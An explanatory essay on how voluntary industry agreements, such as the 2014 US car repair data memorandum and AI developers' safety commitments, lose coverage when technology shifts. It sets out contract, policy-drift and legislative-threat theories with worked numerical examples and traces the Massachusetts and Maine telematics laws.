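# How voluntary industry agreements lose their hold when the technology changes

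## What does it mean for a voluntary agreement to lose coverage?

A voluntary agreement is a set of promises that companies negotiate with a government or another group but are not legally required to keep. It can become less important even if every company keeps its word. Suppose carmakers promise independent repair shops the fault data available through a car's diagnostic socket. Some years later, new cars send the same data to the manufacturer by radio. The promise still covers data from the socket, but a growing share of the data no longer passes through it.

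US carmakers and repair trades signed a voluntary agreement in January 2014. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (AAIA, CARE, Auto Alliance and Global Automakers, 2014) committed carmakers to give repair shops access to on-board diagnostic data through a standard, non-proprietary interface from model year 2018. A separate clause excluded telematics, the wireless sending of data between a vehicle and its manufacturer, except for repair data that dealers received and that shops needed but could not get through the specified tools. The Automotive Service Association, Society of Collision Repair Specialists and Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2023) later made a commitment that they say covers the telematics data required for repairs.

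### Negotiated agreements and company policies

Governments have long negotiated promises from industry, especially to reduce pollution. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, reported more than 300 negotiated environmental agreements in the member states. Most had no legal force. In one sample of seven countries, 97% of the German agreements were non-binding. The Netherlands was the exception, with 90% binding, because each Dutch firm signed its own civil contract. Such contracts fall outside the definition above. Industry groups can also make voluntary agreements with each other. The 2014 memorandum, for example, is between two associations of carmakers and two of parts and repair businesses.

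AI developers have signed several voluntary agreements, two of them recently. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcing it. In December several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse traces these principles to a meeting with King Charles III.

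A company safety policy, by contrast, is a document that one AI company writes alone to say how it will test for and limit severe risks. Börkey and Lévêque would class it as a unilateral commitment, in which firms set both the targets and the rules on compliance. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

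Negotiated agreements and policies that companies write for themselves can overlap. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and each company then wrote its own. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with such a framework. For those developers the policy is no longer purely voluntary, although they still write its content.

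Promises of both sorts depend on a scope clause, which states the companies, products, data or activities the promise applies to. Small changes to this clause can matter a good deal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such change in an earlier set of AI pledges. In July 2023 the pledges applied to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When more companies signed that September, the White House reworded the clause to compare new models with the signing company's own most advanced model instead. If a company behind the leaders built its best model yet, but the model still fell short of the industry frontier, only the September wording would cover it.

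### Why companies sign

Industries usually offer voluntary promises because they face the threat of a binding law. The 2014 memorandum made this bargain explicit. The repair associations agreed to oppose new state laws on the subject for a fixed period, and any carmaker could withdraw its endorsement in a state that passed one. Börkey and Lévêque found that public authorities in Europe generally agree not to legislate unless the voluntary action misses its target.

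Reputation is a second motive, and it is hard to separate from the first. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1984, after major accidents in several countries, when firms feared new legislation, consumer boycotts and pressure from their neighbours. The Canadian programme later included detailed codes of practice and, from 1993, third-party monitoring. French firms adopted their version in 1990, with no recent major accident and no law in prospect. They made the codes optional and reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque take the contrast as a sign of how much outside pressure matters. Two countries are too few to settle the point, but the difference is consistent with their view.

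Companies may also want common standards. The 2014 memorandum gave carmakers one text for all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary AI measures can harmonise practice across jurisdictions with different legal systems.

The mix of pressures that leads companies to make voluntary commitments varies from case to case. Duball describes the September 2026 commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, but President Trump opposed such legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so the threat of a federal statute was probably weak. Public alarm over recent AI security incidents seems to explain the commitment better.

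### Coverage and compliance

Compliance is how far signatories do what the promise requires within its scope. Wang and colleagues tried to measure it for the 2023 White House pledges by breaking the text into 30 indicators and looking for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A company that did the work but published nothing scored zero, so the figures may understate what companies did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports a plainer case of non-compliance, in which eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they promised.

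Coverage is the share of the activity of concern that a promise applies to, and neither finding bears on it. A company could score 100% on a promise that applied to a tenth of what it does. Börkey and Lévêque discuss coverage in this sense for a German industry agreement on greenhouse gases. Its signatories accounted for a little over 70% of industrial energy consumption, and critics objected that an energy tax would have covered all of it.

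Coverage has two parts, which multiply:

coverage = signatories' share of the activity × share of their activity that the wording reaches

The following table gives invented numbers for an imaginary agreement on repair data, at signing and after carmakers have moved much of the data to wireless links and new manufacturers have entered the market.

| | At signing | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories' share of all repair data | 0.90 | 0.70 |
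| Share of signatories' data that the wording reaches | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Coverage | 0.855 | 0.28 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Coverage has fallen by about two thirds, although no one has broken a promise. The formula also helps show where the loss came from. If new manufacturers had arrived but the data had stayed on the socket, coverage would be 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the data had moved but no new manufacturers had arrived, it would be 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. In this example, most of the loss therefore comes from the agreement's wording.

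If breaches are spread evenly over the covered activity, the share of all activity that gets the promised treatment is coverage times compliance. If signatories had kept only half their promises at the start, that share would have been 0.855 × 0.5, or about 0.43, still well above the later share of 0.28 with perfect compliance. An auditor who looked only at compliance would wrongly rank the later situation higher.

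Signatories differ in size, so the fraction of their activity that the agreement's wording reaches has to be a weighted average. If signatory *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the whole activity and the wording reaches a fraction *rᵢ* of what it does, coverage is the sum of *sᵢrᵢ* over all signatories. One large company that changes its technology can therefore reduce coverage more than several small ones.

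The activity counted must also come from the problem the agreement was meant to address, not from the agreement's own text. European rules on product design show why. Manufacturers may offer a self-regulation measure in place of binding design rules, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on self-regulation measures concluded by industry under the Ecodesign Directive 2009/125/EC* set a minimum for each of two factors much like those above. Signatories must hold at least 80% of the market, and the requirements must apply to at least 90% of the units each signatory sells. Together, these minimums guarantee coverage of at least 72% of the market (0.80 × 0.90). An independent body must remeasure the signatories' market share every two years, partly to count new companies that have not signed.

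But the 80% refers to products within the measure's own scope. If manufacturers began to sell a new kind of device outside that scope, the official figure would not change, however popular the device became. The European Union's current ecodesign law keeps the 80% minimum on the same basis. It deals with new technology separately: the Commission can ask signatories for an updated text.

### Four routes of loss

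Coverage can fall because an agreement's wording names an old technology, as in the opening example. The same companies are still signatories and still do the same kind of business, but they now use methods that the scope clause either omits or expressly excludes. This lowers the second factor in the formula.

Coverage also falls when new companies enter the market without signing the agreement. The wording may still fit the technology, but the signatories' share of the market shrinks. The parties to the 2014 memorandum anticipated this and agreed to "strongly encourage" new entrants to the US car market to sign. They could do no more than encourage them, because an agreement among some companies cannot bind the rest.

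Coverage is lost less visibly when a test or threshold stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Many AI promises take effect only once a model reaches some level of ability. Imagine a company that promises extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% on a written exam about computer security. A later model scores 55%, but it can break into real systems when it works as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a terminal to pursue a task over many steps. The promise formally applies to every model the company builds, but it doesn't require extra safeguards for this dangerous one. The second factor should therefore count only activity that the test would catch. Policies that rest on fixed scores are probably the most exposed to this problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names those of xAI and the AI developer Magic as the two that rely heavily on quantitative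 benchmarks.

A threshold can also lose coverage because of its point of comparison. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because, if the comparison were with current tools, the threshold would become harder to reach as those tools improved, even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

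In all of these cases, the agreement loses effect because circumstances change while its text stays the same. This is drift, a term from the study of public policy. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a substantial change in effects without a change in formal rules or their interpretation. A standard example is a minimum wage eroded by inflation. Their definition is broader than the one used here because it also covers programmes that grow as circumstances change. It excludes changes that come from a new reading of an old rule. If a company starts to read an ambiguous promise more narrowly, that is not drift, and whether the company still keeps the promise is a question of compliance.

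The last way an agreement can lose coverage is through a revision that loosens its text. Revisions change the wording openly, and they can also widen coverage. The White House's September 2023 rewording, for example, brought in models from companies behind the frontier, which the earlier clause would have missed. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a research organisation that studies AI safety policies, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and mid-2026, from 1.0 to 3.4. The number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or weaker, but readers can find out by comparing the old and new texts. Drift leaves the text unchanged, so readers can detect it only by looking at what companies now do.

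### Promises made by one company

Negotiated agreements and AI companies' own policies are only partly comparable. For a policy that binds a single developer, the first factor in the formula is just that developer's share of the activity, which is a poor measure of the policy's quality. Adding twelve policies together would not give a figure for the industry either, because they set different thresholds for different dangers. Cohere's and NVIDIA's, for instance, emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone.

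The more important difference is who has to agree to a change. Any of the four associations behind the 2014 memorandum could call a meeting if it thought "changed circumstances" had undermined the text, but all four had to agree to any amendment. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy through its own procedure, and all twelve published policies provide for updates. We would therefore expect negotiated agreements to lose coverage mainly through drift, and company policies to change more often through revision, even if the technology moved equally fast in both industries.

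## Why can an agreement weaken when no one breaks it?

When new technology takes activity outside an agreement, the people this harms can ask the companies to rewrite the agreement. The drift lasts only if they don't ask or the companies refuse. Three bodies of theory help explain why that happens. Some economists study contracts that leave out events the parties could not describe in advance. Political scientists who study the welfare state look at how opponents of a policy can gain by blocking updates to it. A third literature, mostly about pollution, models a voluntary agreement as something firms accept to avoid a law.

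### Contracts with gaps

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore describe a version of the problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller sign a contract and, before trading, learn what the trade is worth and what it will cost. They can't describe every possible future in enough detail for a court to check which one has happened, so the contract has gaps. They can include a procedure for revising the terms, but they can also agree to replace the contract, which limits what any such procedure can achieve.

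A gap in an agreement favors whichever side controls the things both sides need. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and Moore treat ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from it. The owner can use that right wherever the contract does not forbid it, which strengthens its bargaining position. Suppose a repair shop has spent 6 on equipment for a new kind of car, and the repairs would bring in 10 if the manufacturer supplied data that the existing agreement does not cover. If the two sides split the 10 equally, the shop gets 5 and loses 1 overall. In what economists call the hold-up problem, a shop that expects this loss never buys the equipment, although the two sides together would have gained 4.

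The theory works best where the parties did not foresee the technology. The 2014 repair memorandum fits it less well, since its telematics clause shows that the parties knew about wireless data and left most of it out. When parties knowingly exclude a technology, we should also ask who wanted the exclusion and who has kept it in place.

### Blocking an update

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist, applied the idea of drift to American social policy. Scholars had found surprisingly few cuts to welfare programmes after the 1970s, but Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that the programmes had come to protect people against a smaller share of the risks they faced. Incomes had become less stable, part-time work and divorce had become more common, and the rules had not kept pace. Opponents could get much of what they wanted without winning a vote to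 repeal the programmes, by defeating bills that would have updated the rules.

Hacker's main example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on workplace benefits. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Most plans then belonged to insurers, who pooled the medical risks of many firms. After the law passed, companies rushed to set up exempt plans. The clause obstructed states that wanted to extend health coverage, and employers only had to stop Congress from revising it. They did so fairly easily, given their lobbying strength, the complexity of the issue and the many points at which opponents can block a bill in the American system.

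Like these employers, a company that can choose its technology may bring about the change itself rather than wait for it. If a promise costs the company 4 under the old technology and nothing under the new one, it saves money by switching as long as the new technology costs less than 4 more to run. It can then be hard to tell whether the company switched because technology had advanced or because the scope clause gave it a reason to.

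Hacker also argues that the likelihood of drift depends on how hard it is to change a policy formally, and on how hard it is for the people who apply it to use it for new purposes without changing the text.

| | Hard to turn to new ends from within | Easy to turn to new ends from within |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal change is hard** | Drift | Conversion: the same rules come to serve a different purpose |
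| **Formal change is easy** | Layering: a new policy grows up beside the old one | Revision |

A negotiated agreement belongs in the top left cell if its wording is precise and every signatory must consent to any amendment. Each extra signatory makes an update harder. If four associations must all agree, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of accepting a given update, the update succeeds only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A company with a loosely worded policy of its own may not even need to revise it, because it can reinterpret the existing words.

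*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) builds on this, arguing that drift is more likely when a rule's effects are sensitive to its surroundings, when its design does not encourage updating, and when someone can easily block an update. An agreement that names one type of connector, sets no review date and requires unanimity would meet all three conditions. *Layering and Drift* (2005), a commentary on Hacker's argument, adds that programmes that work indirectly, such as tax incentives for private insurance, are more exposed than those the state runs itself. That suggests voluntary agreements are also exposed, since they are among the most indirect forms of policy.

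Scholars differ on how much intention drift requires. Hacker and colleagues define it as deliberately holding a policy in place while its context shifts, though Hacker had earlier allowed that drift may be wholly inadvertent. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen emphasize neglect more. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), which summarizes their categories, describes drift as setting in when circumstances change and nobody actively maintains an institution. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complain that other scholars tend to dismiss such changes as minor adjustments.

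To show that somebody blocked an update to an agreement, we need to find a proposal and the people who stopped it, and a record of broken promises will not contain either. Hacker makes a similar point about the defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s, which had large effects on who had insurance, though a study that counted only enacted changes would miss it.

Hacker also warns against assuming that a policy ought to adjust to every new risk. The warning applies even more strongly to a voluntary promise. A company that offered data from a socket did not promise all repair data forever, and it may have set its terms with that limit in mind. Showing that the company owes more requires a further argument.

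### Agreements made under threat of a law

Hart and Moore's buyer and seller can settle a gap in their contract with money, but a government seldom pays a company to broaden a promise. It can usually offer to hold off on legislation instead, and the value of that offer depends on how likely the legislation is.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting firm, both of which know that a law may follow if they fail to agree. With a single firm, some agreement always exists that leaves both better off. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely, and if the probability is high enough, the cut may reach the ideal level.

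Their model takes the probability as given. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator influence it, for example by gathering evidence and making the case in Congress. Write *C(q)* for the firm's cost of cutting pollution by *q*, *q\** for the cut the law would require, *r* for the cut the firm has already made voluntarily, and *p* for the chance of the law. The firm accepts an agreement to cut pollution by *q*ᵥ if

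*C(q*ᵥ*) ≤ p·C(q\*) + (1 − p)·C(r)*

The right-hand side is what the firm expects to pay if talks fail. The regulator chooses how hard to push for a law by comparing its public benefit, *U(q\*)*, with the benefit of what the firm already does, *U(r)*. If raising the chance of a law to *p* costs the regulator *γ(p)*, the best choice satisfies

*γ′(p) = U(q\*) − U(r)*

The more the firm has already done, the less the regulator pushes. Fleckinger and Glachant call this the preemption effect. In their model, voluntary action by the firm leaves society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, because the action has weakened the threat behind the negotiation. When a law is the regulator's only option, voluntary action makes society better off.

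The result depends on the model's assumptions. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is, but not how likely it is, voluntary action makes no difference to welfare. Fleckinger and Glachant also report that an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the regulator seeks a law before trying for an agreement and can subsidise the firm, gives the opposite result.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers, rather than a regulator, as the group that firms need to deter from seeking a law. Organising is costly for consumers, so firms can deter them with just enough voluntary restraint. Suppose that organising costs 3 and a law would be worth 5 to consumers. If voluntary restraint is already worth 2.5 to them, a law would add only 2.5, so they don't organise. If new technology later reduces the value of the restraint to 1, a law would add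 4, and organising becomes worthwhile. But consumers won't organise until that value falls below 2, so an agreement can weaken somewhat without being challenged, even when everyone can see it happening.

### The bargain in numbers

In an invented example, a government asks a firm for a promise about its current technology. Keeping the promise would cost the firm 4. Without the promise, there is a 0.5 chance of a law that would cost the firm 10, an expected cost of 5, so the firm signs.

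Some years later the firm adopts a new technology that the agreement does not cover. Extending the promise would cost a further 7. A law on the new technology would again cost 10, but the agreement has lowered the chance of one to 0.3, because legislators think the companies have dealt with the matter. The expected cost of a law is therefore 3, so the firm declines to extend. It has no reason to withdraw either, because withdrawing would save 4 but bring back the original threat, with its expected cost of 5. It keeps the old text and does everything the text requires. If a scandal raised the chance of a law to 0.8, the expected cost would be 8 and the firm would agree to the extension.

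| Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law | Would the firm make a promise costing 4? | Would it make one costing 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The row for 0.5 shows that the firm would have refused the extension even if the agreement had not weakened the threat. The new technology makes the promise more expensive, and this alone means the government needs a 0.7 chance of a law, up from 0.4, to get the firm to agree. The preemption effect makes the gap between the actual chance and the required one harder to close, but it did not create that gap.

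Fleckinger and Glachant's condition shows where figures like these could come from. Their model concerns a firm that acts alone before any negotiation, but an earlier agreement should affect a regulator's reasoning in much the same way. Suppose that securing a chance *p* of a law takes the regulator 10*p*² in effort, so *γ′(p)* = 20*p*. If a law on the new technology would bring the public 10, the regulator pushes until *p* = 0.5. If the old agreement still supplies 4 of that benefit, perhaps because some of the new data also passes through the old socket, a law would add only 6 and the regulator stops at 0.3.

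As the socket disappears, the benefit of a law should rise back towards 10. A regulator who notices would push harder for a law, while one who still credits the old promise with 4 would leave the chance of a law at 0.3. But in this example, even a regulator who notices would not save the agreement. With the old promise worth nothing, the chance of a law returns only to 0.5, and the firm still refuses. A law would have to be worth at least 14 to the public before the regulator raised the chance to 0.7.

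The regulator also becomes easier to satisfy. At first, trying for a law is worth 2.5 to the regulator, net of effort (0.5 × 10 − 2.5), so it gains from any agreement worth more than that. Once the old agreement supplies part of the benefit, trying for a law on the new technology is worth only 0.9 (0.3 × 6 − 0.9). The firm would give up as much as 3 for an extension. If the two sides can divide the extension into smaller pieces, we should therefore expect them to agree on a partial update that requires little of the firm. The refusal in the example depends on the extension being all or nothing.

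A full update is less likely than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, a legislature can't bind itself never to return to the subject, so a firm that extends its promise may still face a law. If extending the promise cut the chance of a law from 0.8 to 0.2, it would save the firm an expected 6, and the firm would not pay 7 for that. Second, the firm could lobby instead. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the chance of a law as something the parties fight over. If spending 2 on lobbying would halve the chance from 0.8 to 0.4, the firm's total expected cost would be 6, which is less than the 7 it would pay to extend the promise.

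With many firms, there is also free-riding, which Segerson and Miceli found can make any agreement less likely. A law would apply to the whole industry, so each firm would like the others to pay to prevent it. If one firm's extension lowers the chance of a law only from 0.8 to 0.7, the extension is worth just 1 to that firm.

### What each theory predicts

The theories give different answers about when an update should come, who should ask for it and which clauses should lose their effect first.

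| | Incomplete contracts | Policy drift | Threat of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When updates come** | After the technology has arrived, once both sides can gain from a new deal | Seldom, and mainly when those who block them lose their veto | When the expected cost of a law exceeds the cost of extending the promise |
| **Who asks** | The side that needs access to something the other controls | Those who have lost protection; the other side only has to refuse | Regulators or organised consumers, and firms themselves once a law looks close |
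| **Which clauses go first** | Those that describe a technology whose future form was hard to specify | Those most sensitive to context, such as named devices, fixed amounts and exemptions | Those that are expensive to extend and attract little political attention |

One agreement can fit all three columns. A long period with no update and no bill, for instance, fits both drift and a weak threat. The firms' response to a serious bill is more informative. If the threat models are right, the firms should offer a better text before the vote. Under drift theory, they should focus on stopping the bill and leave the text alone if they succeed. On Hart and Moore's account, a new deal could come without any bill, but its terms should favour whoever controls the technology.

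The cost of extending an agreement to new technology matters under all of the theories. A clause that names an obsolete device can still be easy to update if opening up the new technology costs the company no more than opening up the old one did, so it may last well despite poor drafting. We also should not blame the drafting for a gap that companies would have insisted on anyway.

### Could vague terms and good faith fill the gaps?

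Parties could avoid naming a technology. A promise to give repair shops the data they need, if kept in good faith, would cover a wireless link as well as a socket. Many long business relationships rely on terms this loose, which don't require anyone to foresee changes in detail.

But the firm has to be willing to sign. In the example, suppose the firm initially sees a 0.2 chance that the new technology will ever arrive. A narrow promise then has an expected cost of 4.6 (4 for the promise, plus 0.2 × 3 for the risk of a later law). A broad promise costs 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. With no agreement, the firm faces threats on both technologies, at a cost of 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. It prefers the narrow promise but would accept the broad one if the government refused anything less. If the chance were instead 0.8, the broad promise would cost 9.6 and no agreement only 9, so the firm would refuse. The two costs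 are equal at a chance of 0.5. Broad wording is therefore easier to obtain early, before anyone has invested much in the new technology.

Once the firm has signed, someone must decide what the loose words mean. The Sherman Act, an American competition law of 1890, shows how this can go wrong. Its ban on combinations "in restraint of trade" was general enough to cover business methods that nobody had yet thought of. But as Hacker and colleagues recount, corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a restraint of trade, and used the law against the unions. In the terms of Hacker's table, broad wording can replace drift with conversion. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, find that institutions often change where their rules are hard to interpret and enforce.

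Loose terms can also cause trouble between parties who mean well. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore assume that each side judges the outcome against the best result the contract allowed it. The more outcomes a contract permits, the more likely someone is to feel cheated, and people who feel cheated do only what the contract requires. A tighter contract is harder to adapt to new circumstances but gives the parties less reason to feel cheated.

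Even so, broad wording can change the firm's position. Giving access to the new technology would still cost it 7, but critics can call a refusal a breach under the broad text, whereas under the narrow text it is only a decision not to promise more. If that accusation raised the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.8, the firm would do better to comply. But if the wording is so vague that the firm can plausibly deny the breach, the accusation may hardly raise that chance. This suggests that an agreement should define its purpose clearly but leave the means open, and that it helps if an outsider whom both sides trust rules on disputes.

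Parties need less outside enforcement to act in good faith when they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose reading an agreement generously costs a company 2 a year, and reading it narrowly would lead the other side to end cooperation worth 3 a year. The company has reason to be generous even without a court or regulator. If the new technology raised the cost of the generous reading to 7 a year, keeping the cooperation would no longer be reason enough.

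## What happened to the US car repair agreements when vehicle data went wireless?

US carmakers have made three national agreements with repair businesses on access to repair data. In 2002 they agreed with the Automotive Service Association, a trade body for independent repair shops, to share the service information and tools that dealers had. Other repair and parts groups wanted a law and won one in Massachusetts, where voters approved a ballot measure in 2012 and the legislature settled the final wording in 2013. According to *Vehicle Repair*, a March 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, the measure required carmakers to give owners and independent shops the repair data they gave dealers. After model year 2015, a carmaker that failed to do so could not sell new vehicles in the state.

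In a January 2014 memorandum, AAIA, CARE, Auto Alliance and Global Automakers extended the main terms of the Massachusetts law nationwide. The repair side's promise to oppose new state laws had expired by January 2019. In 2020, Massachusetts voted on a second measure, which dealt with wireless data.

### What the 2014 text covers

The memorandum covers vehicles that manufacturers certify for sale in the United States, except motorcycles, motor homes and vehicles with a gross weight above 14,000 pounds, so it includes nearly all cars and pickups. For model year 2002 and later, carmakers must sell owners and independent shops the same diagnostic and repair information that dealers get, with access available by the day, month or year. They must also sell the tools that dealers use. Prices must be "fair and reasonable". The memorandum does not define that term, but it lists factors to consider,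 such as what dealers pay and what shops can afford.

From model year 2018, a shop should be able to reach a car's diagnostic system with an ordinary computer. Carmakers can provide this access through a standard adapter between the computer and the car, a system entirely inside the vehicle, or a common connection such as Ethernet or USB. The adapter has to meet one of two named technical standards "or any successor" to them. This part of the text therefore allowed for new technology, but only in the form of better wired connections.

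A shop that can't get something the memorandum requires must first complain to the manufacturer, which has 30 days to fix the problem. The shop then has 30 days to appeal to a panel of five. The carmakers' associations choose two members, the repair associations choose two, and all four associations must agree on an independent mediator as chair. The panel has 30 days to decide, so a dispute can take about three months. If the manufacturer rejects the decision, the shop may take "whatever legal measures are available", but GAO describes the memorandum as non-binding, so the shop may have no legal remedy.

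The panel can only consider information or tools that the memorandum requires carmakers to provide. A shop that wants data outside the scope clause has no grounds for a complaint, even if the data matters to its business. The procedure can therefore detect poor compliance, but its records would not show that the memorandum had come to cover less of the data shops want.

### The telematics clause

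Section 2(e) of the agreement attached to the memorandum excludes "telematics services or any other remote or information service, diagnostic or otherwise" that operates by mobile communications. Its examples include remote diagnostics, crash notification, navigation and remote door unlocking.

The clause also has an exception, which restores telematics repair information to the agreement if it meets all of these conditions:

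- the carmaker provides it to dealers
- it is necessary to diagnose and repair a customer's vehicle
- an independent shop can't get it through the standard interface promised from 2018.

Repair campaigners regard the clause as a loophole because carmakers can move diagnostic work to a channel the agreement doesn't cover. Carmakers reply that the exception prevents this. It requires them to share essential repair data if dealers receive it wirelessly and nobody else can get it through the car's diagnostic port.

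The carmakers are right about data that a shop can't do without, but each condition leaves something out. The first covers only data that dealers receive, so it doesn't apply to data that a manufacturer keeps for itself. The second excludes useful but unnecessary data, such as a record of how a fault developed over several weeks. Under the third, a carmaker doesn't have to send a fault code wirelessly if the same code can be read from the car's diagnostic socket, even if the wireless signal would have reached the shop days before the car did.

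The clause on tools probably doesn't entitle repair shops to tools that can contact a car over the mobile network. It requires that shops be able to buy tools with the same "diagnostic, repair and wireless capabilities" as those of dealers. Unlike the clauses on information and on the standard interface, it doesn't begin by making an exception for section 2(e), so a shop could argue that if a dealer's tool can contact a car over the mobile network, the shop's version must do so too. But under section 2(e), nothing in the agreement applies to such services, so "wireless" here is more naturally read as short-range links, for example between a tablet and an adapter in the same workshop.

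### One repair by two routes

Suppose a sensor in a car's exhaust fails and the engine warning light comes on. A technician at an independent shop plugs in a diagnostic tool and reads the fault code. The shop buys a day's access to the manufacturer's repair instructions, fits a new sensor and uses the tool to register the part with the car's computer. The memorandum covers the data and tools for every step of this repair.

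If the car also sends the code to its manufacturer as soon as the light comes on, what the manufacturer does next determines whether it has to share that transmission.

| What the manufacturer does with the code | Can a shop still read it at the socket? | Must the manufacturer share the wireless data? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it, and sends the owner a message suggesting a visit to a dealer | Yes | No |
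| Passes it to a dealer, who calls the owner with a diagnosis and a price | Yes | No |
| Passes it to a dealer and removes it from the socket | No | Yes, if it is necessary for the repair |
| Keeps it, removes it from the socket and fixes the fault with a software update | No | No, because dealers don't receive it either |

The two sides disagree most about the second row. Carmakers argue that independent shops have lost nothing, because they can read the same code when the car arrives. The shops worry that the car will never reach them. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by groups that campaign for repair rights, quotes a Massachusetts shop owner who says that few customers will leave a dealer for a second opinion after a diagnosis. Another repairer says in the report that with the same data his shop could call the customer and have the parts ready. The report also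 describes a General Motors service that sends some maintenance alerts to a dealer of the owner's choice, if the owner opts in, so the second row is not just hypothetical.

In the third row, the exception works as carmakers say it does, but a shop would still need to find out what the dealer had received and show that the repair required it. The situation in the fourth row is bad for dealers as well as independent shops. GAO makes the same point about repairs done by software update, work that some independent repairers fear they will lose.

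### The Massachusetts and Maine laws

The Data Access Law, which Massachusetts voters approved in November 2020, would change the answer in the first two rows. From model year 2022, it requires any car with telematics sold in the state to have a standardised, open platform that lets owners see the car's mechanical data on a phone app and give a repair shop of their choice access to it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, formed by a merger of the two carmaker associations behind the 2014 memorandum, sued within weeks. It argued that no such platform existed, and that opening up vehicle systems without the manufacturer's control would conflict with federal safety law. The state answered that carmakers could comply by switching telematics off, according to a lawyer who follows the case (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). Subaru and Kia had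 already done so in new cars sold in Massachusetts. This treated dealers and independent shops equally, but only because neither would get wireless data. Owners lost the safety and convenience features that depended on the wireless link.

The security concern is serious. GAO notes that researchers have shown how hackers could use flaws in a telematics system to attack many vehicles at once. But two cybersecurity specialists told GAO that carmakers could probably give independent shops secure access to repair data, and all eight carmakers GAO interviewed said they could provide the necessary access through their own closed systems. Much of the dispute is therefore about who controls access, and a carmaker that controls it can decide how quickly and on what terms a shop gets the data.

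Carmakers challenged the law in court, and the state attorney general at first agreed not to enforce it while the case went on. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Defendant's Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023), she gave notice in March 2023 that she would end that agreement on 1 June. Seyfarth's *NHTSA Sides With Automakers* (2023) reports that less than two weeks after that date, the federal vehicle safety regulator told carmakers that federal law overrode the state's. A district judge rejected the carmakers' challenge in February 2025. When the appeal court heard the case a year later, one judge said she was "troubled" by the idea that carmakers should switch telematics off, and the court suggested mediation.

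The attorney general refused because she had no power to amend the statute and expected talks to cause delay, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). The court had still not ruled in late August 2026, almost six years after the vote.

Maine voters approved a similar law in November 2023. Bigelow and Wilson report that the governor vetoed a bill to rewrite much of it, then signed a different bill in April 2026. The new version keeps most of the duty to share telematics data and creates a commission to oversee it, but carmakers now have until September 2027 to provide the platform. In August the Alliance told a federal court that it would also continue its lawsuit against the Maine law.

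Both states' laws cover much more than the national agreements do, but neither state yet has a settled system that repair shops can rely on.

The 2013 Massachusetts law, which was binding and supplied the memorandum's main terms, probably had much the same telematics gap. If it had already covered wireless data, campaigners would have had little reason to go back to the voters in 2020. Comparing the wording of the two texts would show whether they shared the gap. If they match, the law lost coverage in the same way and for the same reason as the memorandum, and the memorandum's voluntary status doesn't explain the gap.

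### A new promise with new partners

In July 2023, shortly before a congressional hearing on repair, the Alliance announced its Automotive Repair Data Sharing Commitment with two repair groups. The REPAIR Act, a federal bill that would have required access to repair data, was already before the House. The timing fits the idea that firms improve an agreement when a law seems more likely.

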